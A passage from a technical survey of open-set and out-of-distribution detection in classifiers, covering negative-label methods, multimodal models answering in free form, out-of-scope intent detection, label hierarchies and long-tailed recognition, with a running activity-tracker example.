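Ansari and colleagues identified three ways in which negative labels cause false rejections. First, a negative label can name a type of known class. A photograph of a daisy had a similarity of 0.319 with "daisy", which is an ImageNet class, but 0.348 with "blue-eyed african daisy", a negative label. If those were the only two names, NegLabel's score for the photograph would be 5%. Second, a negative label can be a proper noun. A photograph of a beach matched "costa rica" better than "beach", although it was not taken in Costa Rica. Third, a photograph can show two things, such as a bee on a sunflower, when only "bee" is a known class.

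NegRefine uses a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to remove proper nouns and types of known classes from the negative labels. When a picture matches both a known class and a negative label, NegRefine checks whether joining the two labels improves the match. The photograph of the bee had a similarity of 0.302 with "bee", 0.319 with "tickseed sunflower" and 0.344 with "bee and tickseed sunflower", so NegRefine raised its score. The two changes help on NINCO, but the method still accepts most of NINCO's unknown images.

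CLIPN avoids an outside vocabulary by training a second text encoder on "no" prompts, such as one meaning that a photo contains no dog. In one version, it finds the most likely known class and rejects the image if the "no" prompt for that class fits better than the ordinary one. The picture from the bicycle ride might fit "driving" better than "walking" but fit "no driving" best, so it would be rejected. CLIPN needs no word for cycling, which may be why it slightly outperformed NegLabel on NINCO despite doing much worse on iNaturalist.

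### Models that answer in their own words

*Multimodal language models* take an image and a question and write an answer, so a user can ask what is in a picture without listing any classes. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 such models on ten datasets with the question "What type of object is in this image?" The models came from eight families, including Qwen2-VL, InternVL2, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3-Vision.

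Free-form answers are hard to score because "sofa" and "couch" are both right. Conti and colleagues therefore used four measures. One checks whether the answer contains the exact label, another uses a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to judge whether the answer is right, and the other two measure similarity in meaning.

On everyday objects and places, Llama accepted 78.7% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, although only 46.4% contained the exact label. On specific car and aircraft models, it accepted 76.7% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers, although none contained the label. These answers had low similarity in meaning to the correct labels, which suggests that they were correct but too general to identify the car or aircraft model, such as "car".

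Other answers were specific but wrong, naming a class easily confused with the right one. Conti and colleagues found that more precise instructions reduced the problem of overly general answers, and step-by-step reasoning reduced these confusions. On flowers, food and pets, Llama, used to grade the answers, accepted at most 64.0% of a model's free answers, while SigLIP, choosing from the full list of class names, was 92.6% accurate.

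Examples in the prompt can show a model what kind of answer the user wants, but they have to be reliable. Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, report that multimodal models struggle in open-world classification when the examples contain imperfect information. Their method, CIRCLE, has the model label the examples itself and then repeatedly revise those labels using the other examples. (Personal concepts, such as one particular dog, remain beyond any general vocabulary until a user adds them.)

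If the tracker's owner takes a picture on a bicycle ride, a model that can answer freely solves the original problem by answering "cycling". But software that counts hours of walking and driving must still handle that answer, usually by matching it to the closest name on its list.

Kisel and colleagues tested that method with ImageNet's 1,000 names. When Qwen3-VL answered freely and a text encoder matched each answer to the closest name, its accuracy on the corrected labels was 76.7%, compared with 71.4% when the model had to choose from the list. For GPT-4o, free answers were worse, at 77.6% compared with 81.3%. (They did not test GPT-5 because of technical problems with access, and OpenAI has since released several newer models.)

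Even when the prompt included the full list of class names, the models sometimes gave a name that was not on it. Such an answer could be evidence that the list lacks a class, and replacing it with the closest listed name discards that evidence. But the signal is unreliable, because the closest listed name was correct for 38.75% of Qwen3-VL's off-list answers. In those cases, the model had only used different words for a known class.

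The accuracy figures also exclude open-set errors. Kisel and colleagues found that 4.3% of the relabelled photographs had no correct ImageNet label, and they counted any answer for those photographs as correct.

### Questions with no right option

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSAJEV*, examined what happens when a multiple-choice question may have no right option. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small multimodal model, to classify aerial photographs by choosing a letter from a list of options. They treated 14 of a dataset's 21 classes as known and the other seven as unknown. Only the letters of the listed options count as answers, so the model cannot reply that none of them is right.

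The model's confidence in its chosen letter had an AUROC of only 38%, so it was usually more confident about photographs from the unknown classes than about those from the known ones. That version had learned its letters from a different list of classes. A version trained without the seven unknown classes reached 76%. Across four settings and two datasets, the AUROC ranged from 38% to 96%, so one test is a poor guide to how the same design will perform after different training.

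As with the ImageNet probes, the model's internal features contained information about unknown classes that was missing from its letter answers. Chen and colleagues compared the features from just before the model chose a letter with features from reference photographs of each known class. This raised the AUROC to between 91% and 99% without further training. The experiment involved one small, specialised model, so it does not show how often a large general-purpose model would decline to choose when every option is wrong.

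### Requests outside an assistant's scope

Text classifiers face the same problem when a user asks for something a service does not offer. CLINC150, a standard dataset for this task, contains 150 kinds of requests, called *intents*, and "out-of-scope" requests that match none of them. Whether a request is out of scope depends on what the service can do, so a language model may understand a request perfectly and still have no correct intent to assign.

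Suppose the tracker's voice assistant can report only how far its owner has walked or driven. A standard system turns each request into a list of numbers, finds the closest intent and rejects the request if the similarity is below a threshold. It can err by accepting an out-of-scope request, rejecting a valid one, or assigning a valid one to the wrong intent.

*Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) adapts HolUE, a method from face recognition, to predict when such a system has made any of these errors. HolUE combines two sources of uncertainty. The first is that a request may lie close to the boundary between two intents or to the rejection threshold. The second is that its wording may be so unclear that its position is unreliable. An assistant can pass uncertain requests to a person or ask the user to rephrase.

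The HolUE evaluation measured how much performance improved as the system set aside its most uncertain decisions. A score of 0 is no better than setting decisions aside at random, and 1 means setting aside all the errors first. On CLINC150, HolUE scored 0.73, compared with 0.52 for a method that considers only the quality of the text. On questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted by topic, the scores were 0.79 and 0.17. These scores measure how well HolUE finds errors, not how many out-of-scope requests the system initially accepted. The system used BERT, a language model from 2018, so the results do not show how well current large language models handle such requests.

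HolUE relies on errors having high estimated uncertainty. But "How far did I cycle today?" differs by only one word from "How far did I walk today?" If the language model gives the two questions similar embeddings, the assistant may report the walking distance with high confidence.

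## Does adding more classes catch more errors?

Adding a class helps most when its inputs are common, or when learning to recognise it makes the network use a feature it would otherwise ignore. But with more classes, there are also more labels that an unknown input can match and more ways to mislabel a known one. In one study, a classifier using a standard detection score accepted 17% of unknown images as known when it had 50 classes and 77% when it had 1,000.

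### A new label can make a feature matter

The most direct way to fix the tracker is to add a "cycling" class and train on labelled rides, so the network can learn to use pedal strokes. But the maker can only do this if they know cycling is missing.

A different class can teach the same feature. Suppose the maker instead adds "stationary cycling", the exercise-bike class from the earlier example. The table shows how far the bicycle ride (30 km/h, 80 strokes) is from each class average, first by speed alone and then by both features:

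| Class | Speed (km/h) | Pedal strokes a minute | Distance by speed alone | Distance by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 5 | 0 | 25 | 84 |
| Driving | 30 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Stationary cycling (new) | 0 | 80 | Not yet a class | 30 |

Logging the ride as stationary cycling is still an open-set error, but it is no longer a false positive for "driving". If the maker only wants to count hours of driving, that solves the problem.

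A distance score can also reject the ride, even though the tracker has no label for bicycle rides. Stationary bikes do not move, so the ride is about 30 units from the nearest logged session, while a new drive is usually within one or two units of a logged drive. A nearest-neighbour threshold of ten would reject the ride and keep the drive.

The Mahalanobis distance might fail here because it assumes the same spread for every class. If driving speeds have a standard deviation of 25 km/h and speeds in the other two classes hardly vary, the shared standard deviation is about 14 km/h. The ride is then only about two standard deviations from stationary cycling, while a motorway drive at 120 km/h is about six from the driving average. The tracker would therefore reject the drive before the ride.

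The number of classes matters less than how they differ. If the maker instead adds running, bus travel and train travel, the tracker has five labels, but none of the activities involves pedalling. The class averages still differ only in speed, so a linear classifier would ignore pedal strokes, by the theorem of Long and colleagues.

### Dogs with and without breeds

Long and colleagues tested this idea on ImageNet's 126 dog classes. They picked 100 of them and trained two networks, each with 100 labels. The first had a single "dog" label for all 100 breeds, plus 99 labels for other objects. The second had a separate label for each breed and none for other objects.

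The researchers then tested both networks on the 26 remaining dog classes, with the 100 familiar breeds as the known inputs. In a separate test, the unknown images showed 20 unseen kinds of object. The table gives AUROC for four of the fifteen detection methods:

| Detection score | Unseen breeds, one "dog" label | Unseen breeds, separate labels | Unseen objects, one "dog" label | Unseen objects, separate labels |
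|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 51.4% | 74.0% | 81.1% | 95.2% |
| Energy | 52.2% | 76.2% | 80.7% | 97.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 50.3% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 98.0% |
| GradNorm (uses gradients) | 50.1% | 58.9% | 61.5% | 94.3% |

With one "dog" label, none of the fifteen methods exceeded 53% on unseen breeds. With separate labels, they scored between 59% and 77%. The pattern held when Long and colleagues repeated the experiment with other random choices of classes. Both networks had 100 labels, so the difference came from what the labels distinguished.

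The results for unseen objects are harder to interpret. The network trained only on dogs detected them better than the one trained on 99 other objects, which seems odd. Long and colleagues suggest that unseen objects stand out to the dog network because they have none of the features that distinguish breeds. But the two networks also faced different tasks. An unseen object is a far unknown for the dog network, while it may resemble one of the 99 objects the other network was trained on.

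In a second experiment, Long and colleagues kept the same images and changed only the labels, replacing ImageNet's thousand classes with broader parent categories. The best AUROC fell on every set of unknown images. The AUROC of a probe trained on the network's features also fell, so the features contained less of the information needed to detect unknown classes. This is better evidence that more labels can help, but it concerns splitting existing classes rather than adding classes from outside the list, which requires new images.

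### Why a longer list can make detection worse

The best-known evidence against large label sets comes from Huang and Li's *MOS* (2021). They trained classifiers on 50 to 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 700 images per class, and measured how well the largest softmax probability detected unknown images. The unknown images were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from two collections, and textures from a fourth. They picked plants and scenes with no matching ImageNet class.

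As the list grew from 50 to 1,000 classes, average FPR95 rose from 17.3% to 76.9%. On the plants alone, it rose 42 percentage points, from 21.0% to 63.4%. In another version of the experiment, Huang and Li kept the total number of training images at 35,000, so the number per class fell from 700 to 35. FPR95 on the plants then rose 57 points.

One reason is that similar known classes split the softmax share between them. In the earlier table of ten recordings, the drive in heavy traffic had a score of 74%, and a threshold of 62% kept all six known recordings. Suppose the maker adds "bus travel", and this drive now gets 38% for driving, 36% for bus travel and 26% for walking. To keep it, the maker has to lower the threshold to 38%, which lets in the rowing and swimming, at 58% and 53%. (The new label would also lower the scores of some unknown vehicles, so the effect isn't all one way.)

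This can't be the whole explanation, because confusion between known classes doesn't lower the energy score. Yet in Huang and Li's main comparison, which used all 1,000 classes, energy had an average FPR95 of 71%, only six points better than maximum softmax probability.

A longer list of classes also gives an unknown image more chances to match one. If the image had an independent 0.1% chance of strongly resembling each class, it would match at least one of 50 classes 5% of the time and at least one of 1,000 classes 63% of the time. Huang and Li make the related geometric argument that the boundary between known and unknown inputs has to go around every known class, so it becomes more complicated as classes are added.

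#### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment measured the drawbacks of adding classes but probably missed most of the benefits. Huang and Li report that all their experiments began with a network already trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, and that the main ones retrained only its final layer. If the test of class numbers did the same, even the classifier with 50 labels used features learned from 1,000 classes. Adding labels could then make the final decision harder but could not teach the network new features, which was the benefit in the dog experiment.

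The unknown images also never belonged to an added class, so the tests could not show the most obvious benefit of adding classes, which is that one of them may be the right answer. The same limitation applied when Miller and colleagues added names to a vision-language model's query set.

Tests with very small label sets show no clear trend. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compares brain-signal classifiers trained on two or three classes, on three datasets. The energy score worked significantly better with two classes on one dataset, while energy and two other methods worked better with three classes on another. The third dataset showed no significant difference. Detection generally improved with accuracy on the known classes, except with two methods.

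### How grouping reduces the cost

Huang and Li's remedy keeps the long list of classes but divides it into groups of similar ones. For ImageNet, they used eight groups: animals, artifacts, plants, fungi, people, natural objects, geological formations and miscellaneous. Each group has its own softmax and an extra "others" label. During training, a photograph of a husky is labeled "husky" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven, so the network needs no outside images to learn what doesn't belong in a group.

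For a new image, the detection score depends on the lowest "others" share in any group:

$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x) = -\min_{k} \; p^{k}_{\text{others}}(x)$$

An image looks familiar if at least one group has a low share for "others". Suppose the tracker has one group for travel on foot and one for vehicles. In the vehicle group, the drive in heavy traffic gets 50% for driving, 45% for bus travel and 5% for "others". The tracker can't tell which vehicle it is, but the drive probably belongs to the group because "others" gets only 5%. If rowing gets 90% for "others" in the foot group and 95% in the vehicle group, the tracker rejects it because even the lower share is 90%.

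With all thousand classes, grouping them reduced average FPR95 from 77% to 40% and left accuracy on the known classes almost unchanged, at about 75%. As the list grew from 50 to 1,000 classes, with 700 images per class, FPR95 on the plants rose by less than five points with groups and by 42 points without them.

The average FPR95 was 53% with two groups, 40% with eight, 68% with 225 and 81% with 789, which was worse than with no groups. Sorting classes into eight groups at random still gave 68%, so part of the benefit comes from training on "others" rather than from grouping similar classes.

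Grouping helps less with near unknowns. Chen, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, kept some ImageNet classes out of training at different levels of WordNet's tree of classes. Removing a large branch produces far unknowns, and removing a small one produces near unknowns. They measured AUROC with and without groups:

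| Unknown classes | Largest softmax share, no groups | Huang and Li's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| Intermediate | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Far | 80.4% | 87.1% |
| All | 78.0% | 77.3% |

The groups helped only with far unknowns, the kind Huang and Li mostly tested. The "others" label has the same weakness as an ordinary "other" class, because its training examples may not resemble later unknowns. In the tracker's vehicle group, "others" would consist of walks and runs. If the network can't detect pedalling, a bicycle ride at 30 km/h still looks more like a drive than a walk or a run.

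An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how narrow such a label can be. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "unknown" class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there. For those animals, adding a label such as "rodent" might have helped more than adding more kitchenware to the "unknown" examples.

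### Answering with a broader label

With a tree of labels, like the one in Hi-OSCAR, a classifier can give a general answer when it can't give a specific one. The tracker could first choose between "on foot" and "vehicle", then between the activities under each. Suppose it assigns a bicycle ride a 95% probability of "vehicle", split equally between driving and bus travel. Each activity then has a probability of 47.5%, which is below a threshold of 80%, so the tracker answers "vehicle".

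Chen and colleagues used this method on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. They counted an answer for an unknown class as correct if it was the closest broader term the network knew, such as "bird" for a junco, a species outside the label set. One version correctly classified about 73% of images from unknown classes and 74% of those from known classes. Accuracy on known classes had been about 82% when the network couldn't give broader answers.

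The eight-point drop exaggerates the harm, because many of the answers that caused it were correct but too general, such as "dog" for a husky. Chen and colleagues also measured how many steps in the tree separated each answer from the right one. For known images, the average hardly changed, because the method also replaced some wrong specific answers with broader ones.

The 73% is less impressive than it looks because only two of the 17 unknown classes were close relatives of known ones. Most errors on unknown images came from answers that were too specific, and the tracker would make the same mistake. If it gives a bicycle ride a 95% probability of "vehicle" and nearly all of that goes to driving, it logs a drive.

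The maker also can't tell from a broad answer whether the class is unknown. The tracker might output "vehicle" because the owner was riding a bicycle, or because it couldn't distinguish a car from a bus. To report "unknown vehicle", it needs separate evidence that the trip fits neither class.

Fleischmann and colleagues propose two thresholds on the largest softmax score. Above the higher one, the system gives a known label. Between the two, it reports an unknown member of the broad category, and below the lower one, it reports something unrelated. Their example is an airport system that should distinguish an unfamiliar aircraft from a piece of jetway it has mistaken for an aircraft.

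In these tests, training with outliers separated unfamiliar aircraft from unrelated images perfectly. But the unrelated images showed dogs, cars and places, and the training outliers came from ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cars. Separating unfamiliar aircraft from familiar ones was harder, especially when they were closely related. All the methods did worse on an unseen variant, such as the Boeing 737-400, than on an unseen manufacturer, such as de Havilland.

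*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) defines the goal as assigning each unknown input to the best-fitting broader category in the tree. *ProHOC* (2025) trains a separate network for each level of the tree and finds that networks trained on broad classes are better at putting unknown inputs in the right broad category. In the dog experiment, breed labels helped a network notice an unfamiliar dog, but a network trained on broader labels may be better at recognising that it is a dog.

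### Learning from many classes, answering with few

A network's final label set doesn't need to include every class it learned from. Designers often *pretrain* a network on a large dataset, then replace its final layer and train it on the classes they want. If the features it learned in pretraining are useful for those classes, the network can still benefit from the larger label set.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests this with difficult unknown images taken from ImageNet's own validation set. It compares networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, with similar networks trained only on the usual thousand, using each network's lowest FPR95 across 21 detection methods. The networks pretrained on the larger dataset had a lower FPR95 in all seven matched pairs, by an average of 4.7 percentage points.

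ImageNet-21k also has roughly ten times as many images, so the extra labels may not account for all of the improvement. Some networks in the study started from CLIP, which was trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. Training these networks on about 12,000 classes before the final thousand reduced FPR95 by another 3.4 points, although it changed accuracy by less than one point. This makes it more plausible that the labels help, but the extra stage also added more training.

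Models can also learn such features without labels. The best network in the study used DINOv3, a model trained on unlabelled images. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which pretraining, both with and without labels, improved detection.

The gains are modest compared with the errors that remain. Even the DINOv3 network had an FPR95 of 64.4%. Some of the "unknown" classes may also have appeared in pretraining, which is useful if the aim is a better detector but makes the results a weaker guide to classes that no one has ever labelled.

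### Which classes are worth adding

The results conflict less than they seem to. Long and colleagues changed the labels while the network was still learning its features, and detection improved when the labels required finer distinctions. Huang and Li appear to have changed only the final layer, and detection got worse. The tracker's maker should retrain the whole network when adding "stationary cycling", because a new final layer can't recover the information that identifies pedalling if the old network has discarded it.

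For a class that users will actually meet, a rough calculation can compare the direct benefit with the cost. Let $p$ be the share of inputs from the new class, $r$ the share of these that the classifier will label correctly, and $c$ the share of all other inputs that it used to get right but now gets wrong. The change in overall accuracy is

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose cycling makes up 5% of trips, the new tracker recognises 90% of rides, and the extra label causes errors on 0.5% of other trips. In 1,000 trips, the tracker gains 45 correct answers and loses about five. If the new class is unicycling, which makes up one trip in 1,000, then with the same rates the tracker gains about one correct answer and still loses about five.

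The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and ignores both rejection and any change in how well the tracker detects other unknown activities. If a rejection threshold already catches most bicycle rides, adding "cycling" mainly replaces refusals with useful answers. But when the existing network gives the same outputs for rides as for drives, the new class catches errors that no threshold on those outputs could.

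A rare class can therefore be worth adding if it helps the network learn a useful feature, even if the tracker never reports that class. The maker could train the network to recognise unicycling, then show users "other" whenever it predicts unicycling. The network would still learn about pedalling, but it would need enough recordings of unicycling and could still misclassify inputs from known classes as unicycling.

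Whether "unknown vehicle" is a good enough answer depends on what the program does with it. It is enough for an app that silences notifications during any vehicle trip, but not for a fitness app that has to count cycling as exercise and exclude driving. The two apps may also need different trees, with cycling grouped with driving in the first and with running in the second.

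## How can a rare class be told apart from an unknown one?

A network trained on only a few examples of a class tends to have low confidence on new examples of that class. Detectors use low confidence as a sign of an unknown class, so a single threshold rejects inputs from rare known classes first. The usual remedies for class imbalance make a classifier more likely to assign rare labels, but they can also make it assign those labels to inputs from unknown classes.

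Suppose the tracker's maker has added "skiing", with its twelve recordings, to fifty thousand walks and fifty thousand drives. The table applies three thresholds on the largest softmax share to 100 new recordings of each activity, with invented results:

| Threshold | Drives accepted (common) | Ski runs accepted (rare) | Bicycle rides accepted (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88 | 10 | 12 |
| 70% | 97 | 40 | 45 |
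| 50% | 99 | 75 | 80 |

Any threshold that keeps most ski runs also accepts most bicycle rides. The maker could easily miss this. If only ten of 1,000 known recordings are ski runs, and walks score like drives, a threshold of 70% keeps about 96% of the known recordings but rejects six of the ten ski runs.

### Why rare classes look unknown

In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, with 100 times as many training images of airplanes as of trucks. They used Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to assign equal probability to every class when given images from outside the dataset. In a map of the network's features, unknown images were separate from common classes such as airplanes but overlapped heavily with rare ones such as horses and ships.

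*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found that rare classes are harder to separate from unknown ones than common classes are. With Outlier Exposure, AUROC was 96.0% for separating common classes from unknown ones, but 82.6% for rare classes. On a long-tailed CIFAR-100, the figures were 84.4% and 64.1%. The paper also reports the opposite error, in which a network confidently labels unknown images as a common class.

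Other detection scores have similar problems. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) notes that the size of a network's features often increases with class frequency, so rare classes can have small features and low logits, just as unknown ones often do. Distances are also unreliable when a class has so few examples. A nearest-neighbour score might use the distance to the twentieth-closest training recording. The tracker was trained on only twelve ski runs, so at least eight of the twenty recordings closest to a new one must be walks or drives. Even a typical ski run can therefore look far from the training data.

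Wang and colleagues compared six detection methods on the balanced and long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, and all six did worse on the long-tailed version. AUROC fell from 85.9% to 72.3% for maximum softmax probability and from 96.7% to 89.9% for Outlier Exposure. Researchers make the long-tailed version by discarding images, so some of the drop may come from having less data overall.

### Three remedies for imbalance

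*Re-weighting* multiplies each training example's loss by a weight that is larger for rare classes. If the weight is inversely proportional to class size, each ski run counts about 4,200 times as much as a walk, and the network may simply memorise the twelve recordings. A gentler version replaces the class size $n$ with an "effective number" of examples:

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is slightly below 1. The formula assumes that each additional example of a class adds less new information. With $\beta = 0.999$, the twelve ski runs count as about 12 examples and the fifty thousand walks count as 1,000, so each ski run has about 84 times the weight of a walk.

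A second remedy is to train the features and the final layer separately. The designer first trains the whole network on the imbalanced data, then freezes the features and retrains the final layer on a balanced sample. The network can thus learn features from every example of walking and driving, while the final layer no longer favours those labels merely because they are common. A version that needs less computation skips retraining and rescales each class's weights in the final layer, which tend to be larger for common classes. Neither version can recover information about skiing that the features lack.

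The third remedy, *logit adjustment*, corrects for class frequency directly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $i$ given an input is proportional to how well the input fits the class, multiplied by the class's frequency $\pi_i$. Cross-entropy training builds that frequency into the logits, and the designer can subtract it again:

$$z_i' = z_i - \tau \log \pi_i$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\tau = 1$ removes the effect of frequency completely if the logits are accurate. In the tracker's data, walking and driving each have a frequency of about 50% and skiing has 0.012%. With $\tau = 1$, the adjustment therefore adds 0.7 to the first two logits and 9.0 to the third:

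| Recording | Logits (walking, driving, skiing) | Answer before | Adjusted logits | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski run | (1, 3, 2) | Driving, 67% | (1.7, 3.7, 11.0) | Skiing, 99.9% |
| Bicycle ride | (1, 3, −2) | Driving, 88% | (1.7, 3.7, 7.0) | Skiing, 96% |

Before the adjustment, an 80% threshold would reject the ski run and accept the bicycle ride as a drive. Afterward, the tracker labels the ski run correctly but logs the bicycle ride as skiing.

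Full adjustment suits a test in which every class is equally common, as in most long-tailed benchmarks. It can reduce accuracy when the classes are as unequal in use as they were in training. If one drive in a thousand looks like a ski run, 50 drives in 50,000 will. Labelling every recording that looks like a ski run "skiing" would then add 50 errors and gain at most 12 correct answers.

Designers can also apply the correction during training. Anudeep and Sundaresan use the loss

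$$\log\left(1 + \sum_{c \neq y} e^{\,z_c - z_y + \tau \log(\pi_c/\pi_y)}\right)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. For a ski run with $\tau = 1$, the last term adds 8.3 to the logits of walking and driving. The network therefore has to score skiing well over 8.3 above both before the loss becomes small, which leaves a wider margin around the rare class.

Logit adjustment assumes that each input has one label. According to *Long-tailed Recognition with Model Rebalancing* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2025), it usually fails when inputs can have several, because common and rare labels then occur together. The paper's method reserves a small part of the network's weights for rare classes by penalising any influence those weights have on common ones. It aims to improve accuracy on known classes, not to reject unknown ones.

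Better accuracy on rare classes does not automatically improve detection. Wang and colleagues combined Outlier Exposure with each type of remedy:

| Added to Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.9% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 39.3% |
| Re-weighting | 89.3% | 70.4% | 72.1% | 39.4% |
| Rescaled final layer | 89.6% | 73.3% | 72.7% | 40.9% |
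| Logit adjustment | 89.5% | 73.9% | 72.6% | 42.1% |

Logit adjustment improved accuracy on both datasets, but no remedy raised AUROC by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### Open long-tailed recognition

*Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) combined long-tail and open-set recognition in one task. A system learns from long-tailed data and is tested on equal numbers of images from every known class, plus images from unknown, or "open", classes. One benchmark, ImageNet-LT, keeps between five and 1,280 training images for each of ImageNet's thousand classes and takes its open classes from another edition of ImageNet.

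Their method lets rare classes borrow features from the others:

1. The network computes an image's ordinary features, $v$.
2. A memory stores a centre $c_i$ for each known class, which training keeps close to that class's features and far from the rest.
3. A small network uses $v$ to choose a weight $o_i$ for each centre, and the weighted sum $m = \sum_i o_i c_i$ becomes the *memory feature*.
4. Another small network chooses how much of each part of $m$ to add to $v$. Common classes usually need little, because their own features are already good.

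For a photograph of a cockerel, a rare class in ImageNet-LT, the memory added features that responded to birds' heads, round shapes and dotted textures. The network with the memory classified the photograph correctly, while an ordinary network did not.

The memory also provides the signal of novelty. Liu and colleagues divide the combined features by the distance from $v$ to the nearest class centre:

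$$v_{\text{final}} = \frac{v + e \otimes m}{\min_i \lVert v - c_i \rVert}$$

Here $e$ holds the amounts chosen in step 4, and $\otimes$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. An image far from every centre gets small features. The next step sharpens the contrast by rescaling a feature vector of length $L$ to length $L^2/(1+L^2)$. If the combined features have length 3, an image at distance 1 from the nearest centre ends up with length 0.9, and one at distance 10 with length 0.08. The second image's logits are then all close to zero, so no class gets a large softmax share.

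The table gives accuracy on known classes in ImageNet-LT when the test includes open classes. Lifted Loss and Range Loss are older methods that adjust the distances between training examples' features:

| Method | Over 100 training images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40.1% | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.295 |
| Lifted Loss | 34.8% | 29.3% | 17.4% | 0.374 |
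| Range Loss with OpenMax | 35.8% | 30.3% | 17.6% | 0.368 |
| Liu and colleagues | 41.9% | 33.9% | 17.4% | 0.474 |

The memory was no more accurate on the rarest classes than the older methods, which also trained on class-balanced batches, but unlike them it did not lose accuracy on common classes. Rejecting unknown classes only slightly lowered its accuracy on the rarest classes, from 18.5% when the test had no open classes.

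The F-measure in the last column is harder to interpret. With the definitions in the paper's appendix, it simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2C}{2C + E + U}$$

where $C$ counts correct answers on known images, $E$ counts errors on known images and $U$ counts open images that the system accepted. A method can therefore raise its F-measure by classifying known images better, without rejecting any more open ones. On Places-LT, a similar benchmark of scenes, the new method's lead over Lifted Loss was only 0.464 to 0.459.

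Wang and colleagues later tested the method purely as a detector on ImageNet-LT, with different unknown classes. Its AUROC was 55.7%, compared with 53.8% for an ordinary network's largest softmax share. Outlier Exposure reached 66.3%, but it had the advantage of training on outside images. Sharing features can also cause errors. Liu and colleagues show an image that their network mislabelled "airplane" because the memory had added features for noses and eyes.

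### Separating rare classes from outliers

Few studies of OOD detection account for class imbalance, according to *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Those that do mostly train with outliers and give rare classes special treatment.

#### Pushing outliers away from rare classes

Wang and colleagues' method, PASCL, uses *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to give similar features to inputs from the same class and different features to other inputs. For an image $x$ from a rare class, the loss is

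$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{e^{s(x,p)/t}}{\sum_{a \in A} e^{s(x,a)/t}}$$

where $s$ measures the similarity of two inputs' features and $t$ is a constant, set to 0.1. $P$ contains other examples of the same class, while $A$ contains those examples, other rare classes and outliers. Suppose a ski run has a similarity of 0.8 to another ski run and 0.7 to an outlier. With only those two inputs for comparison, the loss is 0.31. If training reduces the similarity to the outlier to 0.2, the loss falls to almost zero.

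The loss leaves out common classes, which are fairly easy to separate from outliers and would otherwise dominate training. It also does not pull outliers together, because they come from many unrelated classes.

PASCL then trains a second version of the final layer and the feature-standardising layers on known images, using logit adjustment. The first version decides whether to reject an image, and the second chooses its label. The adjustment therefore cannot cause a rejected bicycle ride to be accepted as a ski run, but it also cannot reverse the first version's rejection of a real ski run.

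On ImageNet-LT, accuracy on rare classes rose from 20.9% with Outlier Exposure to 36.3%, and accuracy on common classes barely changed. AUROC rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%. The accuracy figures also count every known image, including those the detector would reject. At a threshold that catches 95% of unknown images, PASCL rejects 87.5% of known ones, so few images from rare classes would get any label at all. (Wang and colleagues call this 87.5% "FPR95", which reverses the definition used elsewhere in this article.)

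#### An adjusted outlier class

Miao and colleagues' method, COCL, adds an extra class for outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that, on balanced data, training a network to be undecided about outliers worked better than adding a class. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, both approaches had an AUROC of about 90%, but the extra class reduced FPR95 from 53% to 41%. An undecided output may be a poor signal for an outlier when rare classes produce undecided outputs too.

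COCL adds two training losses. One gives each rare class a learned prototype, a typical set of features, and pulls the class's few examples towards it and away from outliers. The other keeps outliers at least a set distance from common classes. At inference, COCL also applies logit adjustment, treating the outlier class as if its frequency were 1. Since $\log 1 = 0$, the outlier logit stays the same while every known logit rises, and the rarest class's logit rises most.

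Suppose the tracker has an outlier class, which gets a logit of 4 for both the ski run and the bicycle ride in the earlier example. The outlier class's share then depends on $\tau$:

| $\tau$ | Ski run: outlier share | Bicycle ride: outlier share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 55% |
| 1 | under 1% | 4% |

If the tracker rejects any recording with an outlier share above 50%, it rejects both recordings at $\tau = 0$ and accepts both at $\tau = 1$. A value of 0.5 separates them, but only because the network already gave the ski run a higher skiing logit. If their logits were identical, no value of $\tau$ could separate them.

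Miao and colleagues added the parts one at a time on ImageNet-LT, using the usual definition of FPR95:

| Method | Accuracy on rare classes | Overall accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 7.7% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Outlier class | 8.0% | 44.8% | 77.5% |
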